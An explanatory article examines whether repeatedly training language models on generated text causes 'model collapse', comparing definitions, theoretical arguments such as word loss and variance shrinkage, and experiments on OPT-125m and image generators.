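# Chinese whispers and model collapse: does repeated training on generated text degrade language models in practice?

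## What the two terms mean and how generated text enters training

Chinese whispers, called telephone in North America, is a children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next until the last player says it aloud. By then the message has usually changed a good deal. Model collapse is the worry that something similar happens to generative models, including the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train language models on text, much of it from the web, and some of the text these models produce ends up in the training material of later models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the name model collapse to the degradation they expect when successive models train on the output of earlier ones.

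The message in the game decays because of two rules. Each player hears only the previous player, so a word that drops out is lost to everyone further down the line. Players also may not ask for a repetition, and no referee compares the message with the original until the game is over. The message would survive much longer if every player had a written copy of the original, or if a referee sent garbled versions back. The comparison with language models therefore holds only to the extent that developers train them under similar conditions, and whether they do is an open question. Theory and small experiments show successive models getting worse. Yet developers of leading models use large amounts of generated text, and those models have kept improving.

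### Training, sampling and the loop

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm goes through a body of text and changes the parameters slightly at each step to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The long first phase, called pre-training, uses text of every kind. Meta used 15 trillion tokens to pre-train Llama 3. A shorter phase on narrower material, called fine-tuning, may follow.

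To sample text from a trained model, a program repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. At temperature 1 the program uses them unchanged, while lower values favour tokens that were already likely, which makes the text safer and less varied. Image generators have comparable settings. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, call this preference for likely outputs "sampling bias" and point out that most people who generate images apply some of it, because typical images look better than unusual ones.

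Training a model and sampling text from it can be repeated in a loop. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) describes a version in which every model starts from scratch. The first model is trained on a real dataset, and each later model is trained with new texts sampled from the model before it, for a fixed number of rounds. Each round is called a generation. Synthetic data are training data that a model produced, also called "generated text" when they are text. Real data are data that no model produced, which here mostly means text that people wrote. In experiments, however, "real" sometimes just means the data that a loop starts with. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran loops of language models whose "real" starting data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.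 This does little harm for their purpose, since a loop can drift away from any starting point.

Researchers who study language evolution use the term "iterated learning" for a chain in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. They do not assume that the output degrades along the chain. In the mathematical model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, for example, successive learners can settle on a stable, structured set of data.

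The usual measure of whether a model has become worse is its loss on real data, which is its average prediction error on real text that developers held out of training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token in that text, averaged over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in twenty would have a loss of about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case 20, and lower is better for both.

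Average loss gives little weight to the tails, the rare items such as uncommon facts, phrasings or dialects. If one document in 10,000 is in a certain dialect, a sample of 1,000 documents from a perfect model would contain none of it about nine times out of ten. If a successor learned only from such a sample, its average loss would barely rise. In *Position*, a review of the research on model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the average error over all real data from the error on rare items alone. The error on rare items can rise while the average stays the same.

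### Three ways of treating the old data

Whether each model learns only from the previous one's output, as in Chinese whispers, depends on what developers do with the data they already have. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 real documents, and each model in the chain generates 1,000 more. Under *replace*, the next model trains only on the newest 1,000 generated documents. Under *accumulate*, it trains on all the real and generated documents so far. Under *accumulate and subsample*, the developer keeps all the documents but can train on only 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The table gives the number of real documents in the next training set.

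| Regime | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) |
| Accumulate | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 3,000 (33%) | 1,000 of 4,000 (25%) |
| Accumulate and subsample | about 500 of 1,000 (50%) | about 333 of 1,000 (33%) | about 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

Only the replace regime reproduces the game of Chinese whispers. In the other two regimes, the share of real text in the pool falls towards zero at the same rate, reaching one per cent after 99 rounds. At that point the model still trains on all 1,000 original documents under accumulate, but on only about ten of them under accumulate and subsample.

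Alemohammad and colleagues use other names for much the same arrangements. Their "fully synthetic loop" is, in its simplest form, replace. In their "synthetic augmentation loop", a fixed set of real data stays in training while generated data join it. They also describe a "fresh data loop", not included in the table, in which every round adds new real data as well. This is closer to the web, where people keep writing, so the real share need not fall to zero.

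### How generated text gets in

The regimes do not specify where the generated text comes from or whether anyone reviewed it before training. In practice, it enters training data by several routes, some of which resemble Chinese whispers much more closely than others.

Most of the public worry is about unlabelled web pages. Developers collect text from the web in bulk, and models now write some of it, with nothing on the page to show this. This is usually called contamination. Shumailov and colleagues have this case in mind when they ask what will happen to future GPT models once language models write much of the text online. For images, Alemohammad and colleagues found the output of four earlier generators in LAION-5B, a web-scraped dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers do not choose this generated material and may not know it is there. The process only loosely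 resembles Chinese whispers, because the generated pages are mixed with real ones and a person who posts a model's text or picture has often picked it from several attempts.

The other routes are deliberate. In rephrasing, a developer has a model write a new version of an existing document, such as turning a rambling forum thread about bicycle brakes into a set of questions and answers. The content still comes from a real source. The model may garble it, but the errors do not build up from round to round as long as each new version is based on a real document and not on an earlier rephrasing.

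Textbook-style generation gives the model much less source material. The model writes the document from a topic or an outline, so most of the content comes from the model, and anything the model lacks will be missing from the document too. TinyStories is an example of this method. It can also serve as an example of distillation, in which one model is trained on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on these stories, which far larger models had written. A small model may gain a great deal from training on a stronger model's output. Distillation becomes a loop only if the small model's own output is then used to train further models.

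Self-training does close the loop, since a developer trains a model on its own output. But developers commonly check that output with a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects generated data, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker, a person or another model. The assumption that nobody checks the data then no longer holds. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies a related arrangement in which people, or programs that encode expert knowledge, correct the generated data before the next round of training.

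Not every kind of selection helps, though. In the image experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues, sampling with a bias towards quality kept quality up but made variety shrink faster than it did without the bias. Selection seems to help when it adds information that the model did not already have. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) therefore groups verifiers with fresh real data, as new external information in the training loop.

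So one can't tell much about the risk of collapse from the percentage of generated text in a training set alone. A training set is "50 per cent synthetic" whether the generated half consists of rephrased encyclopedia articles or unfiltered output from last year's model.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers do not agree on what model collapse is. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages. In early model collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tails of the original distribution. In late model collapse, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. Detecting them requires different evidence, because a model in the early stage may still do well on average loss. Mode collapse is a different problem, in which a generative model produces a few typical outputs instead of the full range of its training data.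 It can happen in a single round of training on only real data.

Other papers use the term "model collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four phenomena called model collapse. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and some switched between several. The eight definitions fall into three groups, which concern loss on real data, the shape of the distribution, and the value of additional data.

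Schaeffer and colleagues also apply all eight definitions to one simple case to show how much the conclusion depends on the definition chosen. In a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to data from the regression before, the error under replace grows without limit. Under accumulate it rises and then settles at about 1.64 times the error of the first model. The last two columns of the table show whether each result counts as collapse under each definition.

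| Family | Collapse means that ... | Collapse under accumulate? | Collapse under replace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on real data | loss rises catastrophically | no | yes |
| Loss on real data | loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | yes | yes |
| Loss on real data | loss rises without limit over the generations | no | yes |
| Shape of the distribution | variety shrinks towards zero | no | no |
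| Shape of the distribution | whole clusters of real data vanish or blur together | no | no |
| Shape of the distribution | the tails vanish | no | no |
| Shape of the distribution | output appears that the real data would never contain | no | no |
| Value of additional data | more data no longer improve the model at the expected rate | yes | yes |

So depending on the definition they use, researchers can report collapse under both regimes, under replace only, or under neither, all from the same results. Schaeffer and colleagues note that papers using the first definition often do not say how large a rise counts as catastrophic.

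Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 image generators on 70,000 photographs of faces. They used the accumulate regime, keeping all the photographs in every round and adding 70,000 generated images from each earlier model, so by the sixth generation one training image in six was real. They measured error with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this error had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

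Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed stock of real data "only delays the inevitable degradation" of the models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reprinted the same curve and drew the opposite lesson: the error reaches a plateau, so accumulating data avoids collapse and does not merely postpone it. Schaeffer and colleagues put the quarrel down to definitions. One team counted any rise in error as collapse, the other only a rise without limit, and a curve that doubles and then goes flat is collapse in the one sense and not in the other. (Two of the review's authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, had also signed the paper on the "avoids" side, though the review does not argue for either definition.)

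This diagnosis seems right, but a little too neat. The definition from Alemohammad and colleagues requires the distance from the real data to grow over the generations, and a curve that has levelled off no longer meets that requirement. In their experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues take collapse to mean notably worsening error and avoiding it to mean bounded error, but error that doubles and then levels off fits both descriptions. The curve also covers only about six generations, so both "inevitable" and "plateau" are predictions about generations that nobody trained, and the levelling-off after the fifth rests on very few points.

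Later papers have not settled on one usage. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* calls degradation "mitigated" when the error levels off above the first model's, and "prevented" only when the chain never does worse than the first model. By that standard, degradation in the face generators was mitigated, which is perhaps the fairest description. But *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) still summarizes the experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues by saying that, without enough fresh data, quality or diversity collapses within a few rounds.

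## The argument that repeated training on generated text must degrade a model

The theoretical argument against repeated training doesn't depend on bad data or a careless developer. In its purest form, it applies even to a perfect model. Shumailov and colleagues make the argument for the replace regime, roughly as follows.

1. Each model in the chain learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output.
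2. A finite sample leaves out some rare items and gets the frequencies of the others slightly wrong.
3. The sample is the only evidence the next model has, so an item missing from it cannot come back.
4. Each generation therefore inherits the errors of all earlier ones and adds its own.
5. Given enough generations, the chain loses the original distribution.

The last step can be proved in simple cases, provided that "enough" can mean any number of rounds of training. Researchers still dispute how many rounds it takes and whether the premises hold for neural networks as developers train and sample them in practice.

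### Three sources of error

On this account, most of the error arises because each model learns from a finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error, and it would disappear with infinitely many samples.

A model that cannot represent the real distribution adds functional expressivity error. If the real data form two separate humps and the model can represent only a single bell curve, the fit will be wrong however much data the developer has. But on its own, this error occurs only once, because the first model is already a single bell curve and the next model can copy it exactly.

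Limitations of the training procedure add functional approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. This error can come from the choice of training objective or from tendencies built into stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters.

These errors build up because, as in Chinese whispers, no step compares a later model with the original. A mistake in the fourth model becomes part of the data for the fifth. One kind of error can also make another worse. A very flexible model may fit the chance features of a small sample too closely and give high probability to text that no person would write. Sampling then produces that text, and the next model learns it. Shumailov and colleagues say only that the errors cascade "more often than not", and they allow that extra flexibility can counteract sampling noise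 as well as compound it. Their main proofs cover two much simpler cases.

### Losing words

In a simple hypothetical language, each word is drawn independently with a fixed probability, and the model is only a table of word frequencies. The table can represent any mixture of words and matches its sample exactly, so the only error comes from sampling. If a word has probability q, the chance that a sample of M words doesn't contain it is (1 − q)^M. This is about 37 per cent for a word expected to appear once, with q = 1/M, and less than 0.01 per cent for a word ten times as common. The next model assigns zero probability to any word missing from the sample, so it never produces that word.

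*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that under full replacement the process is identical to the Wright–Fisher model of population genetics, which describes how gene variants spread or die out by chance in a population of fixed size. A word's expected frequency in the next generation equals its present frequency, so the process has no bias against rare words. But actual frequencies vary by chance, and a word that reaches zero never returns. Rare words are most at risk because they start closest to zero. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) draws the same parallel and uses the geneticists' term "fixation" for the end state, in which one variant has replaced all the others.

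The chain always reaches fixation, because from any table there is some chance that all M draws give the same word, and after that nothing can change. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that a word's probability of being the survivor equals its probability in the original language. This is because the expected frequency never changes and the final frequency is either one or zero. So a word of probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. Shumailov and colleagues give the same figure for the chance of losing an item, which is easy to misread as the chance of losing it in a single generation.

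Seddik and colleagues also calculate how fast variety declines along the way. They use the sum of the squared probabilities, and one minus that sum is the probability that two randomly drawn words differ. Take two random draws from the new table, which records M sampled words. With probability 1/M both draws land on the same sampled word, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the old model, and they differ as often as before. Expected variety therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − 1/M in each generation:

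expected variety after m generations = (1 − 1/M)^m × original variety

With M = 1,000, variety falls by about one per cent after ten generations and by half after 693. The decline looks gentle partly because this measure, like average loss, gives little weight to rare words.

Real text also has word order, and the damage appears first in phrases, so a word can survive after the distinctive phrases around it have gone. Riis studies n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As an illustration, he fitted a model with a two-word context to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and ran the loop for ten generations of 120,000 tokens each. Rare two-word contexts vanished, so the model had to fall back on shorter ones, and its continuations became more generic.

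### Losing spread

In the other case that Shumailov and colleagues work out, each model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. The loop draws M numbers from the curve, estimates their mean and variance with the standard unbiased formulas, and uses these for the next curve. The variance V then follows a simple rule:

V(next) = V(now) × χ²(M − 1) / (M − 1)

Here χ²(M − 1) is a chi-squared random variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom, whose average is M − 1. The random factor therefore averages one, so the expected variance stays constant, but in almost every run the variance goes to zero.

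Both statements can be true because the factors multiply. If each factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the factors would average one, but a run with one of each would end at 0.75 times its starting variance. A few runs grow very large and keep the average at one while most runs shrink. For the actual rule, the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(M − 1), so a typical run multiplies its variance by about exp(−1/(M − 1)) per generation. Its variance halves in about (M − 1) × ln 2 generations, or about 69 for M = 100 and 693,000 for M = 1,000,000.

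Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated 10,000 such chains with M = 100, a known mean and a starting variance of 1. The variance was below 0.05 in about a tenth of the chains after 100 generations and in more than 70 per cent after 500. By then the average squared error had risen above 12,000, mostly because of one chain whose variance exceeded 10,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that the average is a poor guide for a developer, who will train only one chain, and they define collapse by what an individual chain is almost certain to do.

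In the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero and that the expected distance between the latest curve and the original grows without limit. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, this growth comes from the mean, not from the vanishing tails. The theorem uses the squared Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one would have to move probability to turn one curve into the other. It has one part for the difference in means and another for the difference in spread. Each new mean misses the previous one by a random amount with variance V/M, so after m generations the expected squared displacement is m/M times the original variance, which grows without limit. The part for the spread stays bounded. Schaeffer and colleagues write that it goes to zero, which is not quite right, since a curve that has shrunk to a point still differs in spread from the original,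 but their argument holds as long as this part is bounded.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the mean in any one run settles at a finite value, because its steps shrink along with the variance. For large samples, a short calculation puts the final mean in the median run about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began. That is a serious error, but the infinite distance in the theorem again comes from a few extreme runs.

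### A floor under what more data can buy

Neither case helps much in predicting how much a model will improve with more data, which is what developers usually want to know. Test error normally falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) study what happens to that law when the data come from a model that has lost its tail.

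The argument assumes that items follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common item has probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than one. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law. The learner is deliberately crude, answering correctly on every item it saw in training and failing on all others. When it is trained on T real items, its error falls in proportion to T^(−(1 − 1/β)). With β = 1.5 this is T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves the error.

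Now suppose a generator produces only the k most common items, and the learner trains on T samples from it. Apart from constant factors, the error on real data becomes

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

More samples shrink the first term but not the second. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the items beyond the cut make up about 2.4 per cent of real data, and the learner will always fail on them. Additional generated data stop helping much after roughly k^β samples, which is about 32,000 here.

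A generator can also lose its tail because it learned from a finite sample. If it learned from T₀ real items, it will have missed most items beyond a rank of about T₀^(1/β), and the error floor becomes T₀^(−(1 − 1/β)). A learner trained directly on the T₀ real items would reach the same error, up to a constant. In this model, then, an unlimited supply of generated text is about as useful as the real text the generator learned from.

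A single round of training on generated text produces a plateau in performance. Performance declines with repeated rounds because each generation raises the error floor by the same amount, so the penalty grows in proportion to the number of generations. Training the earlier models on larger samples delays this decline. With β = 1.5, if every earlier model learned from 1,000 times as much data as the final one, the penalty takes about ten generations to match the final model's ordinary error.

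Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction by training a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The greatest common divisors of random pairs have a natural tail of rare values, since a divisor of k occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A network trained on correct answers learns new divisors in sudden bursts. When the network was trained on another network's answers, its improvement levelled off and some of the bursts never occurred. They report a similar loss of scaling when they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on its own output.

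This is collapse in the sense that additional data becomes less valuable, which is a weaker result than it may sound. A developer could train on generated text, reach the floor, and still have a model about as good as the generator. The result also depends on which model generates the text. If that model is much stronger and has a longer tail, the floor may be well below anything the developer could achieve with the real data available.

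### How many generations it takes

The usual reply is that collapse is too slow to matter. Seddik and colleagues put the expected number of generations until a single word remains between the order of M and the order of M², where M is the number of samples each model learns from. In their simulations it was close to M. Both bounds also grow with the variety of the original distribution. If each model learned from 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did, total collapse would be trillions of generations away. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting "takes a long time" in simple models with large samples and nearly optimal estimates. Even Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of their theoretical claims concern the limit of infinitely many generations, and that complete collapse may or may not occur after a few.

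This reply refutes the claim that a model ends up repeating one word, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that rare words disappear. Suresh and colleagues show that how long a word survives depends on how often it occurred in the original corpus. For a word that occurred c times in a much larger corpus, the chance that it has vanished after k generations is close to exp(−c × g), where g equals 1 in the first generation and later falls roughly as 2/k. The table is calculated from this formula.

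| Occurrences in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | Gone after 10 generations | Gone after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 14% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The table does not include the size of the corpus. A larger corpus protects a word only by containing it more often. It also adds new names, local facts and phrases that occur only once or twice, and these are as likely to be lost among trillions of tokens as among thousands.

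*First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when the first item should be lost. In simulations with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first item disappeared after about 46 generations on average, almost exactly as the formula predicted. Total collapse in the same system should take roughly a million generations. The researchers then trained a small neural network on its own predictions of sequences with 30 possible states, using 100,000 samples per generation, and repeated the whole chain 100 times. The first state vanished after 310 generations on average, and the spread of times again matched the formula, which has no adjustable parameters. The counting argument therefore holds for at least one trained network, where sampling noise mattered far more than imperfect learning. It is not yet known whether the same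 is true of a language model, which has a vastly larger range of outputs.

The figure of trillions is also doubtful because M, in the analysis of Seddik and colleagues, counts the samples for one context, meaning one particular run of preceding words. Most long contexts are rare even in a huge corpus. If a context occurs 20 times per generation, a model that simply counts words will lose half the variety of its continuations in about 14 generations. A neural network should lose variety more slowly because it pools evidence from similar contexts, but these formulas don't give its rate of loss.

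### Errors that larger samples do not remove

All these timescales assume that each model copies its sample about as accurately as is statistically possible. Xu and colleagues drop that assumption and treat the chain of models as a random walk through the possible parameter values. The sample size determines how long each step is, and any bias in the estimation pushes the steps in a common direction. Their results cover a broad class of models with a fixed number of parameters, under some conditions on how reliably training recovers those parameters.

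A chain of models can stay near the truth without real data after the first round if its estimates are unbiased and its samples grow slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number. For the mean of a bell curve, each generation adds an error with a variance of one over its sample size. With a constant sample size, the total variance grows without limit, but if the sample doubles every generation, the total never exceeds twice the variance of the first model's error. The proof that collapse is inevitable therefore applies only if samples grow too slowly. Developers have used more data over time. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Meta pre-trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what it used for Llama 3. However, larger samples cannot recover words that an early round has dropped, and each increase requires more computing power.

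Bias makes the requirement stricter. If the bias shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the sample size must grow faster than the square of the generation number. If the bias stays fixed however large the sample, no growth is fast enough. Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with two ways of estimating a mean. One is unbiased but uses only 100 samples, and the other uses 200 samples but adds a constant of about 0.07. Both have the same average squared error in a single generation, so a developer who measured only that error would see no difference between them. After 100 generations, the random errors of the unbiased estimate have largely cancelled, leaving a typical displacement of about 1 in each dimension, while the constant has added up to about 7.

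Common ways of sampling from language models introduce a fixed bias. Dohmatob and colleagues single out top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, often 90 or 95 per cent. This cuts off the tail of the distribution however large the sample is. If every model learned perfectly from infinitely many samples and the developer used a 90 per cent cut-off each time, the words that survived ten generations would be ones that originally made up only about 35 per cent of the text. Sampling at a low temperature has a related effect. A developer can avoid both effects by sampling at temperature 1 without a cut-off, but the text will then contain more errors and oddities.

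The argument assumes that lost items never return. This holds for a table of frequencies, but a neural language model gives every token some probability, however small, so a word missing from one sample can appear in a later one, much as mutation can restore a lost gene variant. Riis accordingly limits his theorem to models that assign zero probability to whatever they have not seen. However, the probability of an unseen word reflects the network's general tendencies and no longer the original text, so a rare word may come back, but a rare fact that needs several particular words in the right order is unlikely to. Top-p sampling prevents even rare words from returning this way, because it sets the smallest probabilities to zero.

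Random error can also move a later model closer to the real distribution than the first one was. Xu and colleagues calculate how often this happens. For the mean of a bell curve, the probability is always below one half, however fast the sample size grows and however much real data the first model was trained on. Their calculation assumes that no real data is added after the first round and that nobody selects among the samples.

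## The experiments in which models degraded

The proofs do not establish how fast a real language model gets worse. In the same *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had pre-trained and released. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by the previous one.

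To produce that text, they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with another 64. This gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original. A perfect model would have reproduced wikitext2. They trained the next model on these continuations, then had it continue the same real blocks. The chain ran for nine generations, and they repeated it five times with different random seeds.

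Fine-tuning OPT-125m on the real wikitext2 articles lowered its perplexity on that dataset from 115 to 34. When the team kept no original data for later rounds, the models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". In a second version, the team mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into every generation, trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, and reported "only minor degradation".

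The experiment became famous for one sample, in which the models continue a passage about who designed the towers of medieval English parish churches. The first model continued with architectural history that was already wrong, dating a church to both the 18th century and the late 19th in the same sentence. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages. The ninth wrote about some of the world's largest populations of black-tailed jackrabbits, then listed white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed ones until the output reached its 64-token limit at the word "yellow".

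The researchers used a language model made by Meta, and the phrase about black-tailed jackrabbits occurs once in the printed sample, at the head of a list. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* wrongly states that the researchers had made their own model and that its last version repeated the phrase "continuously". The sample is nonsense, but it is a single example that the researchers picked, so it doesn't show how common such nonsense was.

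### How much worse the models became

If the figure of 20 to 28 points means that perplexity rose by that amount, later models reached 54 to 62, which is 59 to 82 per cent above the first model's 34. This roughly fits the published chart, whose scale runs from 35 to 60. The figure can't mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, because the chain started at 34.

Schaeffer and colleagues read the corresponding chart in the 2023 preprint differently. They describe perplexity rising at first, then falling to a plateau 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. From a starting perplexity of 34, that plateau would be about 38 to 51, so the two ranges do not overlap.

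Perhaps the *Nature* text gives the peak and Schaeffer and colleagues give the plateau. The low end of their range may also come from the runs that kept 10 per cent of the real data, since the *Nature* chart for those runs stops at 42. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), a secondary analysis of values read off the *Nature* charts, offers some support for the first explanation. It finds that perplexity jumped in the first generation trained on generated text and then partly recovered, though apparently it never fell back by more than about two-thirds of its largest rise.

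If that is right, the curve doesn't look much like Chinese whispers, because most of the damage came in one step and did not keep growing over the next eight rounds.

Schaeffer and colleagues also take the plateau to suggest that the tails had not vanished, but average perplexity alone cannot show that. The *Nature* paper also contains evidence against this. When scored by the first model, more and more of the later generations' text had low perplexity, meaning that it was highly typical. A growing minority, however, was text that the first model would hardly ever have written.

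### What the design can show

The team generated text with five-way beam search rather than by drawing tokens at random. Beam search extends several continuations at once, keeps the five most probable at every step and finally outputs the most probable of all. It favours likely text, so it would narrow the output even of a perfect model. Because beam search passes over rare items systematically, the experiment also hardly tests the main theoretical argument, which rests on the luck of random draws.

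Beam search also tends to repeat phrases. To check whether repetition alone explained the result, the team added a strong penalty for repeated words. The models then produced poorer continuations in place of the repeats, and perplexity doubled compared with the original. This shows that repeated phrases were not the only problem, but the penalty replaced one distortion of the output with another. Plain random sampling would have been a better check.

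Other features of the design probably made the damage smaller. Real text entered every round as prompts, even in the version that kept "no original training data". The models also started from weights pretrained on far more text than wikitext2 contains. Even at a perplexity of about 60, the degraded models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning, so they had still learned a good deal from generated text.

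Shumailov and colleagues did not filter the generated text, and their model was tiny, with 125 million parameters. They predict that they could "easily replicate" the results with larger models and without fine-tuning. They may be right, but they say they chose not to test this because of the carbon emissions.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reran the experiment without beam search or real prompts. Each generation started again from Meta's pre-trained weights and learned from 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens, which the previous model had generated without a prompt at temperature 1. Over ten generations, perplexity rose from 47 to 102. With 10, 30 or 50 per cent fresh real text in every round, it levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 respectively. Degradation therefore does not depend on beam search. But because Le changed the decoding and the prompts together, the comparison doesn't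 show how much each contributed to the original result.

Le also counted rare words, meaning those outside the 1,000 most common. By the tenth generation, the fully synthetic training text contained 59 per cent as many of them as the first training set. The Wright–Fisher model predicts only 33 per cent. Le's explanation is that the pre-trained weights, a source outside the chain, put rare words back into the text.

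Models trained from scratch have no such reserve. Le trained a simple model, which counts three-word sequences, on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations of training on its own output, it kept 20 per cent of the rare words, exactly as the Wright–Fisher model predicts. A small transformer trained on the same book, which generated text one letter at a time, kept only 4 per cent after six generations, mainly because it misspelled most rare words in the first round. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore understate how many rare words repeated training from scratch would remove, although a single book is a very poor substitute for a pre-training corpus.

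### Losing variety

Three other studies, which first appeared in 2023, looked at variety as well as error. These early results come from small models, but they show that the kind of damage depends heavily on how researchers sample from the models.

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT-350M for six generations under the replace regime, separately for news summaries, scientific abstracts and short stories. One of their measures is the percentage of three-word sequences in a fixed amount of output that are distinct.

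| Task | Top-p cut-off and temperature | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.1 and 0.3 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories | 0.9 and 0.7 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

The first model in each chain learned only from human text, so for stories, more than four-fifths of the total fall in variety happened before any model trained on generated text. A model that samples conservatively produces less varied text than people do, even without repeated training on generated text.

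Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in creative tasks such as stories. Their figures support this only for variety of grammar, where the score for stories fell by 54 per cent between the first and sixth models, slightly more than for news. On the measure in the table above, stories lost the least over the same period, falling 13 per cent compared with 28 for news and 39 for abstracts. Each task had its own sampling settings, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the sampling. They also measured variety of meaning by comparing numerical representations of sentences, and it barely changed in any of the three tasks.

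The abstracts show how such a loop can exaggerate a common habit. Many real abstracts in computational linguistics include a link to the researchers' code or data. By the fifth generation, a model asked to finish one abstract about translation inserted five links.

Guo and colleagues also tried two changes to the story chain. When they discarded the 20% of stories that a grammar checker rated lowest, variety fell faster, presumably because the checker gave conventional sentences higher ratings. Mixing in human stories that no earlier model had been trained on slowed the decline only slightly. Fresh data seemed to help more in Le's experiment, but Le measured prediction error under unbiased sampling, whereas Guo and colleagues measured the variety of text sampled at a low temperature.

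Software can't easily judge whether a story has become worse, so the experiment in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* uses short logical expressions that a program can evaluate, such as "not ( True and False )". The first model, with 10.6 million parameters, learned from 10,000 different true expressions. The researchers ran the loop for 50 generations and sampled at temperature 0.8.

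In the replace condition, about a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, and by the sixth generation none were. But a sample of 10,000 contained fewer than ten different expressions by generation 21 and only one by generation 39. The researchers conclude that the loop might improve correctness while it destroys variety.

The control runs suggest that whichever kind of expression was in the majority tended to take over, and that the models were not becoming better at logic. When the runs started from false expressions only, the errors disappeared in the same way and the output became entirely false. When they started with equal numbers of true and false expressions, two of five short runs moved towards true ones, one moved towards false ones and two stayed balanced. This is close to the fixation that the theory predicts, sped up by low-temperature sampling.

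Variety declined far more slowly when the researchers kept all old data and made a tenth of each new batch real, falling by 22 per cent over 50 generations. When a quarter of each batch was real, it fell by about 11 per cent. The researchers expect variety to reach zero eventually even in these chains, but it did not come close in any run. Most of the results come from a single run per setting.

The image experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues show the effect of sampling most clearly, because the team ran the same loops with and without a bias towards typical images. They trained every generator from scratch. When each generation's images replaced the previous training data and sampling was unbiased, faint cross-hatching in generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and handwritten digits were illegible by the tenth. With the bias, the digits stayed legible, but the variety shrank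 to nearly a single version of each digit. The language experiments seem to follow the same pattern. Le's unbiased sampling produced garbled text and rising error, while the conservative settings of Guo and colleagues produced fluent but repetitive text.

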